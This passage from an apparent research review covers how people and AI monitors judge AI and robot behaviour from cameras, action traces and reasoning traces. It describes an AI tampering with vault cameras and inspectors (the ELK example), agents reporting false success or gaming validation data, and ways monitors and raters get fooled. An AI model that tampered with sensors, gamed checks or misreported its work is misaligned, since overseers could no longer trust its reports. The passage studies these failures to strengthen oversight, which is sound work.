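For a robot, the equivalent of a test run is a recording, which can also leave out evidence that raters need. The robot hand in front of the camera fooled raters because a single view couldn't show depth. Such gaps seem common. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, labeled 1,117 videos of real robots performing 52 tasks, with up to three cameras recording each attempt. More than a third of the single views gave only partial or insufficient evidence for judging the task.

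The researchers then tested 27 AI evaluators on the videos, checking whether each evaluator's output rose when the robot made progress and fell when it lost progress, for instance by knocking over the shelf it had just filled with books. Hiding the decisive camera view made nearly every evaluator they compared less accurate. None of the evaluators had a way to report that it couldn't tell. When the camera showed nothing relevant, most evaluators that compared two frames at a time still reported progress.

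A developer can easily let human raters decline to judge, as people could when comparing two clips in the original RLHF experiments. Without that option, a rater who can't see the outcome has to guess, and the reward model learns from the guess as it would from any other verdict.

Additional cameras helped the five evaluators that could take each camera's images as a separate input. All five did better with a poor main view and two other views than with one good view alone. Another evaluator, which received the views tiled into a single picture, did no better with the extra views. Liang, Lin and colleagues also found that even a good view doesn't guarantee a good judgment. General-purpose models noticed a dropped object fairly often but were much worse at noticing an object in the wrong place. Unlike a drop, a wrong placement looks like progress to anyone who doesn't check it against the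 instructions.

These evaluators were all AI models. Few studies have varied what human raters of robots can see. In one of them, *Point of View*, Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) used virtual reality to show 24 people a robot moving through a group of pedestrians. Each participant watched from above, from the viewpoint of the pedestrian nearest to the robot's path, and from the viewpoint of the one farthest away. The robot passed 0.95 meters from the nearest pedestrian and 2.53 meters from the farthest.

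The robot followed the same paths in every view, but raters found it more disturbing from the nearest pedestrian's position than from above. The average ratings over three versions of its behavior were 2.74 and 2.26, respectively, on a seven-point scale. Ratings of how sociable it seemed didn't differ significantly between those two views. The effect of viewpoint on how disturbing the robot seemed is modest, and might be stronger or weaker with a real robot.

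Both views were accurate. The overhead view showed exactly where the robot went, but it didn't convey how it feels to have a robot pass that close. According to Agrawal and colleagues, most studies of how sociable a robot seems rely on the overhead view. A robot trained on ratings from that view could learn to pass closer to people than they would like.

### When the AI can alter the sensors

A second camera is a good remedy for a blocked view. It is a less certain remedy when the AI can interfere with the cameras. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain the difficulty with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. The vault contains so many sensors and machines that people can't operate it themselves, so they leave it to an AI, which works as follows:

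1. A prediction model takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
2. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and another model learns to imitate their judgments.
3. The AI searches through many sequences of actions and carries out one whose predicted footage scores well.

This procedure scores actions only by the camera footage they produce. If the footage is the same, a sequence of actions that stops a thief would get the same score as one that lets the thief leave with the diamond and alters the camera to keep showing a diamond.

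Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates this point with two worlds that produce identical camera footage. In one, the diamond is safe, and in the other, someone has stolen it and hacked the camera. A judge who relies only on the footage must give the same answers in both worlds, so the judge's J for this pair would be zero, and more care, time or expertise wouldn't raise it.

People could install more sensors, have cameras watch one another, or send someone into the vault to look. Christiano, Cotra and Xu think that many independent sensors are a sensible precaution, but they don't want to depend on them because a capable enough system might defeat them all. In the worst case, it would incapacitate the inspector and write the inspection report itself. They also think it is dangerous for people to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI.

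How much another sensor adds depends on whether a single act can fool both. Suppose each camera has a 10% chance of missing a theft. If the cameras fail independently, the chance that three of them all miss it is 0.1³, or 0.1%. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that the thief alters the recording system that all three share. The chance that they all miss the theft becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1³ ≈ 5.1%

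Adding more cameras to the same system can never bring this below 5%. An AI that searches for good-looking footage makes the problem worse, because whenever altering the recording system produces the best footage, the search will tend to select that option. One sensor the AI can't reach is therefore much more useful than a fourth camera.

One way to protect a sensor from tampering is to keep it secret. Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes how this might fail. The AI could notice the hidden sensor, or work out from people's past behavior where they were likely to put one. Another proposal is to investigate afterwards, for example by building an X-ray machine to check whether a room is really empty. That fails if the AI has also altered the instruments that record the result. If an AI designs the experiment, the experiment itself might create signs of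 tampering, so an alarming result would prove little.

The center presents these as possible failures, without estimating how likely they are, because it wants methods that work even in the worst case. A more modest, practical lesson for developers of current systems is that they should keep at least some of the evidence out of the AI's reach and shouldn't count several readings from one compromised computer as separate pieces of evidence.

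### Detecting the fake

Christiano, Cotra and Xu pursued a different solution, which was to extract the information a prediction model uses. To predict that a hacked camera will keep showing a diamond, the model must somehow account for the hacking. If people could extract that information, they could find out whether the diamond was still there.

They could try training the model to answer such questions on easy cases, where people are sure of the truth. But two ways of answering would fit the training examples equally well. The model could report what it has worked out about the diamond, or it could predict what a person would believe after watching the footage. The answers differ only when the footage is misleading, and people can't supply reliable training examples for those cases. To address this, Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* suggests identifying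 the normal reason why the diamond appears on camera in untampered examples, then testing whether the same reason accounts for new footage.

To make the problem measurable, Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research built four datasets in which each example comes with several yes-or-no measurements of whether some outcome occurred. In a trusted part of each dataset, the measurements always match the truth. The untrusted part includes some "fake positives", where every measurement is positive but the outcome didn't occur. A detector has to distinguish these from real successes without being trained on any labeled fakes.

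| What the detector must determine | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a diamond is still in a vault after a short Python program runs | The vault's reported shine, hardness and contents | Four methods beat simple baselines |
| Whether an AI in a story will really reach its profit target | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by calling the bank and in the transaction records | The best method beat the baselines but was far from perfect |
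| Whether a text meets a condition that triggers certain edits | Whether the edited text has three properties that those edits would add | The best method beat the baselines but fell well short of the ceiling |
| Whether a program is correct | Whether it passes each test | Simple baselines did better than the specialized methods |

In one fake positive from the vault dataset, the robber's code removes the diamond and leaves a rock that is just as hard. Other code changes the shine reading and the printed list of contents, so all three measurements indicate a diamond.

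The method that did best on the stories relied on several measurements. When some are favorable and others aren't, something may have interfered with them. The detector learned what interference looks like from these inconsistent examples, then looked for similar signs in examples where all the measurements agreed. Extra sensors can therefore help even when an AI can alter every one of them. As long as some attempts at tampering are incomplete, the resulting disagreements can help expose the complete ones.

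The results are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers created the discrepancies themselves, without any tampering by an AI, and their detectors used small language models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. Roger and colleagues also describe the vault result inconsistently, saying in one place that the best methods come close to a detector trained on the true answers and in another that none of them does. Of the four tasks, they considered only checking programs against tests close to a problem that developers would soon face, and their specialized methods failed to beat the baselines on it. They attribute this mainly to their model, which was poor at predicting test results and at recognizing correct programs even when trained on the true answers.

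## The case for showing what an agent did

Test results and camera images show what an agent achieved, but often not how it did it. An action trace, the record of the agent's steps, can reveal shortcuts that produce results that look as good as those of honest work, or better.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example based on a real problem in automated research. A coding agent had to choose between several versions of a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. It delivered one version and reported an improvement because that version got 75.0% of the validation examples right, compared with 71.7% for the starting version. But the chosen version had trained on 80 extra examples, eight of which were altered copies of validation examples, so the higher score was poor evidence of a better classifier. A rater who saw only the scores would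 probably have approved it. In another example, an agent reported that its program had passed a live check of an outside service. All four checks had passed, but they used a stored response, and no request reached the service.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that 72% of failed runs contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure occurred. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. A careful reader of the trace could in principle have caught many of these errors.

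The trace also helps separate failures that look alike. In 44 of the runs, a checking step approved something it should have rejected. The underlying problem was a wrong decision in 16 of them and a fabrication in another 16, while the rest came from garbled handoffs between agents, misread observations or faulty instructions. Each of these causes needs a different correction. Finding the cause takes care, though, because the step people pick as decisive often comes after the one where the mistake began.

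Agents can also do harm while completing a task. For *What Did It Actually Do?*, Peng and Li (2026) interviewed 16 people about agents that operate a person's own computer. Participants worried that an agent might change settings, install software or leave something running without their noticing. Several doubted they could tell whether uninstalling the agent had removed everything. In one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, an agent automates a local service as requested but leaves a network port open and a process running in the background. A rater who checks only that the service works would rate this a success.

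Inspecting the computer afterwards could reveal the open port, but only if the rater thought to look for it. In the comparison by Setia and colleagues described earlier, the AI judge given the trace caught fewer harms overall than the judge given the final state, but it caught ten that the other judge missed. This suggests that a trace is more useful alongside the final state than in place of it.

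### What users care about besides the result

People who use agents have preferences about how the agents work. Computer Agent Arena is a website where a user sets a task and two anonymous agents attempt it on identical virtual computers. The user watches recordings of both, judges whether each succeeded and votes for the better one. In *Computer Agent Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2,201 votes from 1,058 people on 12 agents.

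Success mattered most. Agents that completed more tasks correctly won more votes, and when both agents succeeded, people didn't consistently prefer the faster one or the one that took fewer steps. The researchers also examined 100 selected cases and found that people sometimes preferred an agent that hadn't finished but had understood the request, made useful progress or tried to correct its own mistakes. Agents that asked the user one or two questions won most often, while those that asked none or many won less often.

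This is good evidence that people's votes depend on more than the final state, but weaker evidence about which behavior they reward. The 100 cases weren't a random sample, and tasks that prompt a sensible question may differ from other tasks. It's also unclear whether people value a careful process for its own sake or use it to guess whether the result is right. Many of the tasks were open-ended, with no single correct answer to check against.

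The screen recordings also left out some of what the agents did. One agent, CoAct-1, could write code and call other software as well as click and type. Some of its errors happened in those calls and never appeared on the screen, so voters could see that something had gone wrong but not what.

### Three studies of people checking traces

People may not find the decisive evidence in a trace even when it is there. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem using Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Its interface shows the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. The paper reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

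They first watched people use the existing interface. Participants had the agent work on three tasks at once: putting a pizza in an online shopping cart, collecting all the tuna appetizers from a recipe site, and working out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Participants could change the plan, take over the browser or try again, but 16 of the 31 completed attempts still ended with a wrong result, including 10 of the 12 at the aquarium task.

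One participant asked for garlic puffs and fries as well as the pizza. The log listed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. The log was the agent's own account, while the browser showed what the store had received. When a description and a screenshot disagree, the screenshot is usually better evidence, but the participant had to compare them to notice the disagreement.

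In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Another saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but trusted it anyway. Participants complained that the trace was long, repetitive and hard to pick up again after working on something else.

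The researchers then tried three shorter displays. Each participant judged nine finished runs, three per display. In each set of three, two answers were wrong and one was right. Eight of the participants had been in the earlier study. The full trace was available throughout.

| Display | What it showed | Correct judgments of wrong answers | Correct judgments of right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
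| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | A written justification linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | The requirements for a correct answer, and the assumptions the agent had made | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The list of requirements and assumptions did best, but the comparison is weak. Each display was tested on different tasks, so the flowchart may have had the hardest ones. Each percentage for wrong answers is based on 23 judgments, and the best and worst displays differ by six judgments. Participants could also answer that they had too little information, which the researchers counted as correct for some tasks. Participants' written comments about their decisions are more informative than the percentages.

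### Why a reasonable process is misleading

Participants who approved a wrong answer often explained that the agent's steps seemed logical. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." This reasoning checks the agent's plan but not how well the agent carried it out. A high-level view of the process, such as a flowchart, can help raters tell right answers from wrong ones only when the mistake is in the plan. If an agent opens a staff directory, looks up the right department and then copies the wrong name, the flowchart would look the same as one for a successful run.

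Evidence could reassure participants in the same way, just by being present. Some participants approved wrong answers because the display showed support for every criterion they could think of. When several screenshots supported one point, participants didn't always open them all.

The list of requirements separated each fact from the steps that produced it, and one participant described the context as "very torn apart." Participants using this display returned to the full trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations. Seeing the sequence of events can help raters find errors. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had never checked whether a review's author had a child. The same participant explained that an early mistake makes everything after it unreliable, which is hard to see when the steps are out of order.

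Participants' rankings showed the same conflict. On average, they liked the full trace least of the four displays, but those who also ranked the displays by how useful they were for checking an answer put the full trace first.

### Faster checking and misplaced confidence

For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface meant to keep the advantages of both. It placed the requirements and assumptions below the trace and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. Marks showed whether the agent had met a requirement, contradicted it or left it unresolved.

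Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with the standard display and four with the new one. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per run and could use the web freely. In the table, g is the difference between the two averages in standard deviations.

| | Standard display | New interface | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
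| Time taken to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence when approving a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |
| Confidence when approving a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 |

With so few people, all of these effects are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, and the interval for time also includes zero. The interval for confidence in wrong answers, 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes zero.

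The gain in accuracy amounts to two judgments out of 48. The published averages also imply that participants approved 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The only improvement was in the number of correct answers wrongly rejected, which fell from two to none. This is discouraging for training an AI, because approving wrong answers teaches it to repeat its mistakes.

The change in confidence could matter just as much. With the standard display, people were less confident when they wrongly approved an answer than when they rightly approved one, so a developer could have sent the least confident approvals to another rater. That difference disappeared with the new interface.

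One likely reason is that the marks were based on the agent's own account. The researchers prepared them by hand, and if the agent wrongly claimed in its trace that it had met a requirement, they marked it as met. A tool that relied on the trace would make the same mistake. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the conspicuous green check marks may have raised people's confidence. Participants also tended to check whatever was easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

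Traces may still be useful despite these results. Even with the standard display, participants accepted 22 of the 24 right answers and 11 of the 24 wrong ones, a J of about 0.46. A rater who believed the agent's closing message in the desktop tasks described earlier would have had a J of 0.02. The trace doesn't account for the whole difference, because the tasks were different and many participants in this study redid the work on the web. Redoing the work may also have hidden some of the new interface's benefit. Several participants said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday use.

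A trace is also poor evidence of what an agent failed to do. Participants could check the sources the agent had consulted, but they couldn't easily tell whether it had overlooked better ones. They valued the list of assumptions partly because it showed choices the agent could have made differently.

### Showing what changed

Ordinary logs leave much of the checking to the reader. *HANSEL* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts search results by price and filters them by location. A user who follows the link to the source may see the page without those settings and have to recreate the search before checking the answer. This extra work gives people a reason to take shortcuts. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described spot-checking agents' work instead of reviewing it in full.

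One way to help is to organize the trace around its effects. Peng and Li designed an interface called AgentTrace with five views:

- a timeline of the task
- a map of the files, accounts and other resources the agent touched
- a history of the permissions it used
- the reason for each action, such as the user's request or an instruction on a web page
- a summary of the changes that remain after the task

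Twelve people who hadn't taken part in the interviews tested a mockup of AgentTrace. Each person inspected three scenarios with AgentTrace and with a chat-style summary plus a simplified log. AgentTrace raised the share of correct answers about what the agent had done from 61.3% to 84.7%, and the average number of risky actions participants identified from 2.1 to 3.8 out of five. Participants also gave more specific plans for cleaning up afterwards, and their confidence in judging safety rose from 3.1 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale.

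Here confidence rose along with performance, unlike in the Grunde-McLaughlin study. The results probably differ because the studies asked different kinds of questions. A complete trace records everything the agent did, so it shows whether the agent edited a settings file, but checking whether the agent found the correct price for an aquarium pass requires facts outside the trace. People may therefore be much better at using traces to judge side effects than to judge whether an answer is right.

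The comparison probably overstates AgentTrace's advantage, however. A simplified log leaves things out, so some of the improvement may have come from extra information rather than better organization. The researchers also prepared the scenarios and planted the risky actions themselves. They measured how many of those actions people found, but not how many harmless actions people flagged. A real version would have to record every relevant change before it could display any of them.

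### Pointing to the decisions that need checking

Another approach is to have software pick out the few decisions that deserve a person's attention. Sun and colleagues created AgentMonBench, a benchmark for this. The monitors they tested are AI models, so the scores don't measure how well people would do. Only one of the benchmark's three parts, FeedbackTrace, uses action traces. The other two give the monitor a software project and the document describing what the software should do.

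One of those, SilentSwap, tests whether monitors can find changes that ordinary tests miss. The researchers used AI to alter documented behaviors in working projects. For example, a program that scores answers might accept an answer with a similar meaning where the documentation requires an exact match. They kept a change only if the project's existing tests still passed and a new test of that behavior passed before the change and failed after it. Each of the 100 projects received five such changes. The monitors had to name exactly five, which makes the task easier than real oversight, where nobody knows how many problems there are.

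FeedbackTrace comes from 100 real coding sessions in which a user objected to something the agent had done. A monitor is given the session up to the objection and has to identify the decision that prompted it. In one example, an agent's cleanup step risked deleting data that the user wanted to keep.

To help the monitors, Sun and colleagues built what they call an Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. For a trace, it works like this:

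1. Software divides the record into small pieces of evidence and keeps a link from each one to its source.
2. It groups the pieces into behaviors, each consisting of a demand, the agent's action and the response.
3. It groups related behaviors by task and records explicit connections between the groups.
4. The monitor reads the organized record and names the decision that the user should check, citing the evidence.

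Fixed rules carry out the first three steps, so no AI model decides what the graph contains. The table compares five of the eight monitors with and without the graph. For SilentSwap, the score measures how well the code the monitor identified overlapped with the code that had changed, up to a maximum of 1. For FeedbackTrace, the score is the share of sessions in which the monitor cited at least one correct piece of evidence.

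| Monitor | SilentSwap, original material | SilentSwap, with graph | FeedbackTrace, original material | FeedbackTrace, with graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.560 | 0.708 | 51% | 57% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.555 | 0.681 | 55% | 61% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.464 | 0.671 | 55% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.294 | 0.425 | 48% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.288 | 0.408 | 34% | 37% |

The graph improved all of these scores, but a model can find the right code without understanding it. GPT-5.6 Sol located the changes much better with the graph, yet its score for explaining how the behavior had changed stayed at 0.598.

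A monitor that flags everything would also find every important decision, so the researchers ran a separate test with 50 sessions that needed the user's attention and 50 that didn't. With the original traces, GLM-5.3 flagged 46% of the sessions that needed attention and 36% of those that didn't. With the graph, it flagged 54% and 16%, raising J from 0.10 to 0.38. Even with the graph, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% and 84%, so a rater who relied on it would have to check nearly every session.

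Most of the remaining failures happened even though the monitors had the evidence they needed. Sun and colleagues examined the failures of three monitors on FeedbackTrace, and in every case the supplied material included the decisive events. On SilentSwap, it did so in roughly 70% to 80% of the failures to locate a change. This resembles the failed runs in which agents ignored evidence that contradicted their errors. Better organization helps, but the reader still has to recognize what the evidence means. Sun and colleagues didn't test whether the graph helps human readers do that.

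### Separating what the agent assumed from what it knew

A rater needs to know whether the agent treated a requirement as met and, separately, whether anything in the trace supported that. The check marks in the Grunde-McLaughlin study combined the two. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, developed a method that records them separately.

An AI model splits the user's goal into individual requirements. At each step, it records which requirements the agent's next action treats as settled and which ones the evidence supports, with a pointer to the relevant part of the trace. Fixed rules discard claims without a valid pointer and label any mismatch between the action and the evidence. For example, if the agent acts as though it has the youth price when the trace doesn't contain one, the label is "ungrounded." If the trace contains the price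 but the agent acts as though it were missing, the label indicates missed evidence. A language model then turns the resulting report into a short explanation.

The method separates outside evidence from evidence the agent produced itself, such as its reflections. But it still counts a requirement as consistent when only the agent's reflections support it, and labels it "self grounded." The method could therefore fail to mark an estimated price as a mismatch if the agent had written that price in its notes. A rater would need to treat the "self grounded" label as a warning.

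To test the reports, a human annotator built reference versions for 32 runs. The scoring was strict: an error in any detail made the whole entry wrong. The method's reports reproduced 81.6% of the entries on average, compared with only 6.1% when the same AI model filled in the same kind of report directly.

The researchers also had the model summarize traces directly in prose, as a developer might do to save raters time. Human evaluators judged 46% of these summaries unfaithful to the trace but rated 73% favorably for completeness. A rater who read only the summary could easily get a false account that seemed complete. The model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was small, and stronger models may write more faithful summaries.

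People gave favorable overall ratings to 97% of the explanations based on the structured reports, compared with 31% of the direct summaries. But Vineis and colleagues did not ask them to use the explanations to catch an agent's mistakes. Participants in the last Grunde-McLaughlin study also liked the clearer interface, yet they approved just as many wrong answers with it.

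## The case for showing the model's reasoning

An action trace shows what an agent did, but often not why. Many models also write a reasoning trace before they answer, and a rater who reads it may learn what the model was trying to do. In one of the failed desktop runs described earlier, for example, the agent's reasoning contradicted its claim of success.

Showing the reasoning can also make mistakes easier to find. Someone checking a long calculation can read through the steps until they reach the first wrong one, but if they have only the final number, they must redo the work.

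Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) suggested in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* that understandable reasoning may eventually help people notice when a system uses deceptive or unethical means to get an attractive result. Their experiments dealt only with mistakes in grade-school mathematics.

### Marking the first wrong step

Uesato and colleagues gave raters a word problem, a correct solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake. A step had a major mistake if it contained incorrect information, or if the model would have to undo it to reach the right solution. The researchers then labeled every step before the mistake as correct and the rest as incorrect. They discarded about a fifth of the data because some raters disagreed with others too often and some problems were ambiguous. That left labels for 1,560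 solutions.

They used these labels to train a reward model that predicts, after each step, whether the reasoning so far is correct. Another reward model was trained only on whether the final answer was right. Raters then checked 200 correctly answered problems from each system for wrong steps. In the table, "majority vote" means the model wrote 96 solutions and the most common answer was used.

| Training | Right answers with a wrong step | Wrong final answers |
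|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for right answers, with a majority vote | 19.8% | 23.5% |
| Imitated human solutions, with a majority vote | 11.4% | 22.3% |
| Imitated human solutions, then used a reward model trained on final answers | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Imitated human solutions, then used a reward model trained on step labels | 3.8% | 12.9% |

The top row shows a good reason to let raters see the reasoning. About a fifth of that model's correct answers had a faulty step in their reasoning, and a rater who saw only the answers would have approved them all.

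In the bottom two rows, however, step labels did no better than final answers. The 0.4-point difference is well within the noise. Uesato and colleagues were somewhat surprised to find that the reward model trained on final answers agreed more closely with people's step labels than with the answer labels it had learned from. They warned that this might be specific to the dataset. In short arithmetic problems, a wrong step usually produces a wrong answer, so a reward model may learn a lot about the steps from the answer alone.

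Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, tried harder problems and far more labels. Raters at OpenAI's request marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, which produced 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The researchers used the labels only as far as the first wrong step. Their reward model estimates the chance that each step is correct, and the score for a solution is the product of those chances:

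score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A ten-step solution scores about 0.90 if each step has a 0.99 chance of being correct. If the chance for one step falls to 0.2, the score falls to about 0.18, so a single suspicious step is enough to give a solution a low score.

To test the reward model, Lightman and colleagues had a language model write many solutions to each of 500 problems and let the reward model pick one. The reward model picked a correct answer for 78.2% of the problems. On recent science and mathematics exams it scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. Today's models can solve much harder problems, so only the differences between these scores still matter.

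This comparison wasn't quite fair, because the two reward models had learned from different solutions. Raters had mostly seen wrong solutions that an earlier reward model had scored highly. The researchers estimate that this selection made each label about 2.6 times as useful. For a cleaner test, Lightman and colleagues had their best reward model, in place of human raters, label the same solutions both ways. Step labels gave better results at every dataset size.

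I would expect labels that carry more information to be more useful, and collecting the extra information may take little additional work. Lightman and colleagues point out that a rater without an answer key already has to look for the first mistake to decide whether a solution is correct.

Both studies provide little evidence of how well people judge answers when they can see the reasoning, because raters also had help checking it. Raters in the first had a correct solution beside them, and the labeling screen in the second showed the correct answer. Lightman and colleagues also used the reward model only to choose between finished solutions, not to train the language model, so they couldn't have seen the language model learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

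### From labeling steps to auditing them

Human step labels are expensive, so researchers soon looked for substitutes. *LeanPRM* (2026) lists several. Math-Shepherd, for example, has a model finish a solution many times from a given step and checks how often it reaches the right answer. If six of eight attempts succeed, the step might get a score of 0.75. OmegaPRM uses a tree search to collect such labels at larger scale. *LeanPRM* itself uses Lean, a program that checks formal proofs.

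Other developers ask an AI model to label the steps. *PRO-Step* (2026) did this for models that look up information before they answer. People labeled a sample of only 50 runs to check the AI's work, and they agreed with 84% of its step labels.

Some of these substitutes change what a label means. Lightman and colleagues valued step labels partly because such labels reward reasoning that people endorse. A count of successful continuations measures how often a step leads to the right answer, which is closer to judging by results, so a step that no person would accept could still get a high score.

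*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects more broadly that a model trained to judge steps can be gamed just like a model trained to judge outcomes. It favors fixed checks where possible. It also notes that, outside mathematics, it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, so developers have to estimate this from the eventual outcome.

### Judging an answer with and without the reasoning

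In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high school graduates to judge, without an answer key, AI answers to problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough mathematics, physics and chemistry to follow an explanation, but most couldn't solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

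The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. The other four saw the answer with either the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against it. These arguments were post-hoc explanations written by a different model from the one that had answered. Other researchers had tried a similar two-sided format in fact-checking.

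| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accuracy | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

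In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the reasoning trace accepted more right answers than people who saw no reasoning, and almost exactly the same share of wrong answers. J was about 0.21 with the trace, compared with 0.06 for the answer alone, and the arguments for and against did no better. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces are persuasive but not informative, because they make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are correct, but their results don't support this.

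The last column of the table also fits poorly with the paper's conclusion. "False trust", the measure in that column, was highest among people who saw only the answer. Palod and colleagues attribute this to the participants' limited knowledge, but they recruited all five groups in the same way.

The conclusion fits the one-sided argument somewhat better, since people who saw it accepted slightly more wrong answers. But the number of right answers they accepted rose much more.

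The two formats with the best accuracy would affect training differently. The trace reduced false alarms but left false acceptances unchanged, so raters would still approve more than half of a model's wrong answers. Showing arguments for and against reduced false acceptances by about seven percentage points, but with roughly 100 judgments of wrong answers in each group, that is only about one standard error and could easily be chance. The trace's reduction in false alarms is about twice its standard error, which is suggestive but not strong evidence, especially as each person contributed several judgments.

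One of the paper's examples suggests how the two-sided format might help. The model had correctly calculated an integral. The argument against its answer listed mistakes someone could have made, such as forgetting a factor of one half, but didn't identify any the model had made. A reader who notices that the objections are all hypothetical has some reason to trust the answer.

Before each judgment, participants also rated how well they knew the problem. Among those who said they couldn't solve it, accuracy was 58.9% with the trace, 56.7% with arguments for and against, and 46.7% with the answer alone. But among those who said they knew the answer immediately, accuracy was 80.0% with the answer alone and only 63.6% with the trace. These subgroups were probably small, and each was made up of different people. If the pattern is real, reasoning may help raters who can't solve the problem and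 distract those who already know the answer.

People also seem to have used the clarity of the trace to judge the answer. When they said the trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they said it hadn't helped, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. A confusing trace was apparently a useful warning, but a clear one was a much less reliable reason to accept the answer. Participants in the action-trace studies made a similar mistake when they approved wrong answers because the agent's steps seemed logical.

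### The layout people like and the one that works

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) asked whether the form of the reasoning matters. They had GPT-5 solve the same problems in six formats and kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six. They then planted a single error, such as a wrong calculation or a false premise, in some of the solutions. Fifty people, recruited through announcements in university classes, tried to identify the step with the error.

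| Format | Participants who preferred it | Planted errors located | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| One of several attempts, with the level of agreement | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Plan first, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| General template applied to the problem | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

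The most popular format stated a plan before carrying it out, but people missed over 40% of the errors in that format and hardly any in plain step-by-step reasoning. A plan may make readers confident in the approach without helping them notice errors in later steps, much as the flowchart did for action traces.

The sample is small. Each person gave one verdict per format in this part of the study, so no format received more than 50 verdicts, split between altered and unaltered solutions. The false alarm rates of 7.7% and 19.2% would correspond to two and five mistakes out of 26. The gap in locating errors is large enough that the small sample is less likely to explain it.

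The researchers also didn't plant the same errors in every format. On one of the three sets of problems, which required people to combine facts from several passages, they planted errors only in the template format and the series of smaller problems. This makes those two hard to compare with the rest, but doesn't affect the comparison of planted errors between plain reasoning and the plan-first format. A more general problem is that each participant saw the same problem in all six formats, some with errors and some without, so they could have found an error by comparing the versions, which a rater with a single trace can't do.

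Real traces are also much longer than these solutions, which averaged about four steps. In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) cite a small reasoning model that wrote more than 15,000 tokens, or word fragments, on an average mathematics question. Their software divides a trace into phases, such as the initial solution and later verification, and summarizes each one. The reader can open a phase to see the original text.

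Eighteen people read a model's reasoning as plain text and in two visual layouts, each on a different problem. They wrote better summaries of the model's strategy with the visual layouts, and 17 of the 18 preferred one of those layouts. But they were no better at judging whether the answer was correct. Seventeen were right with the plain text, 17 with nested blocks and 16 with a timeline. The study shows that layout can help people understand a trace, but the problems were too easy to reveal much improvement in judging answers, so it is still unclear whether layout helps people catch a wrong one.

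### Missing steps and agreeable verdicts

Readers catch an error they can point to more easily than a missing step. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one AI judgment each about whether something in a picture was morally acceptable. The researchers started with sound reasoning and, in most cases, removed an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. They also varied the verdict so that it matched the benchmark's label in half the cases. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

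| Reasoning | Reported an error, overall | When the verdict matched the label | When it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
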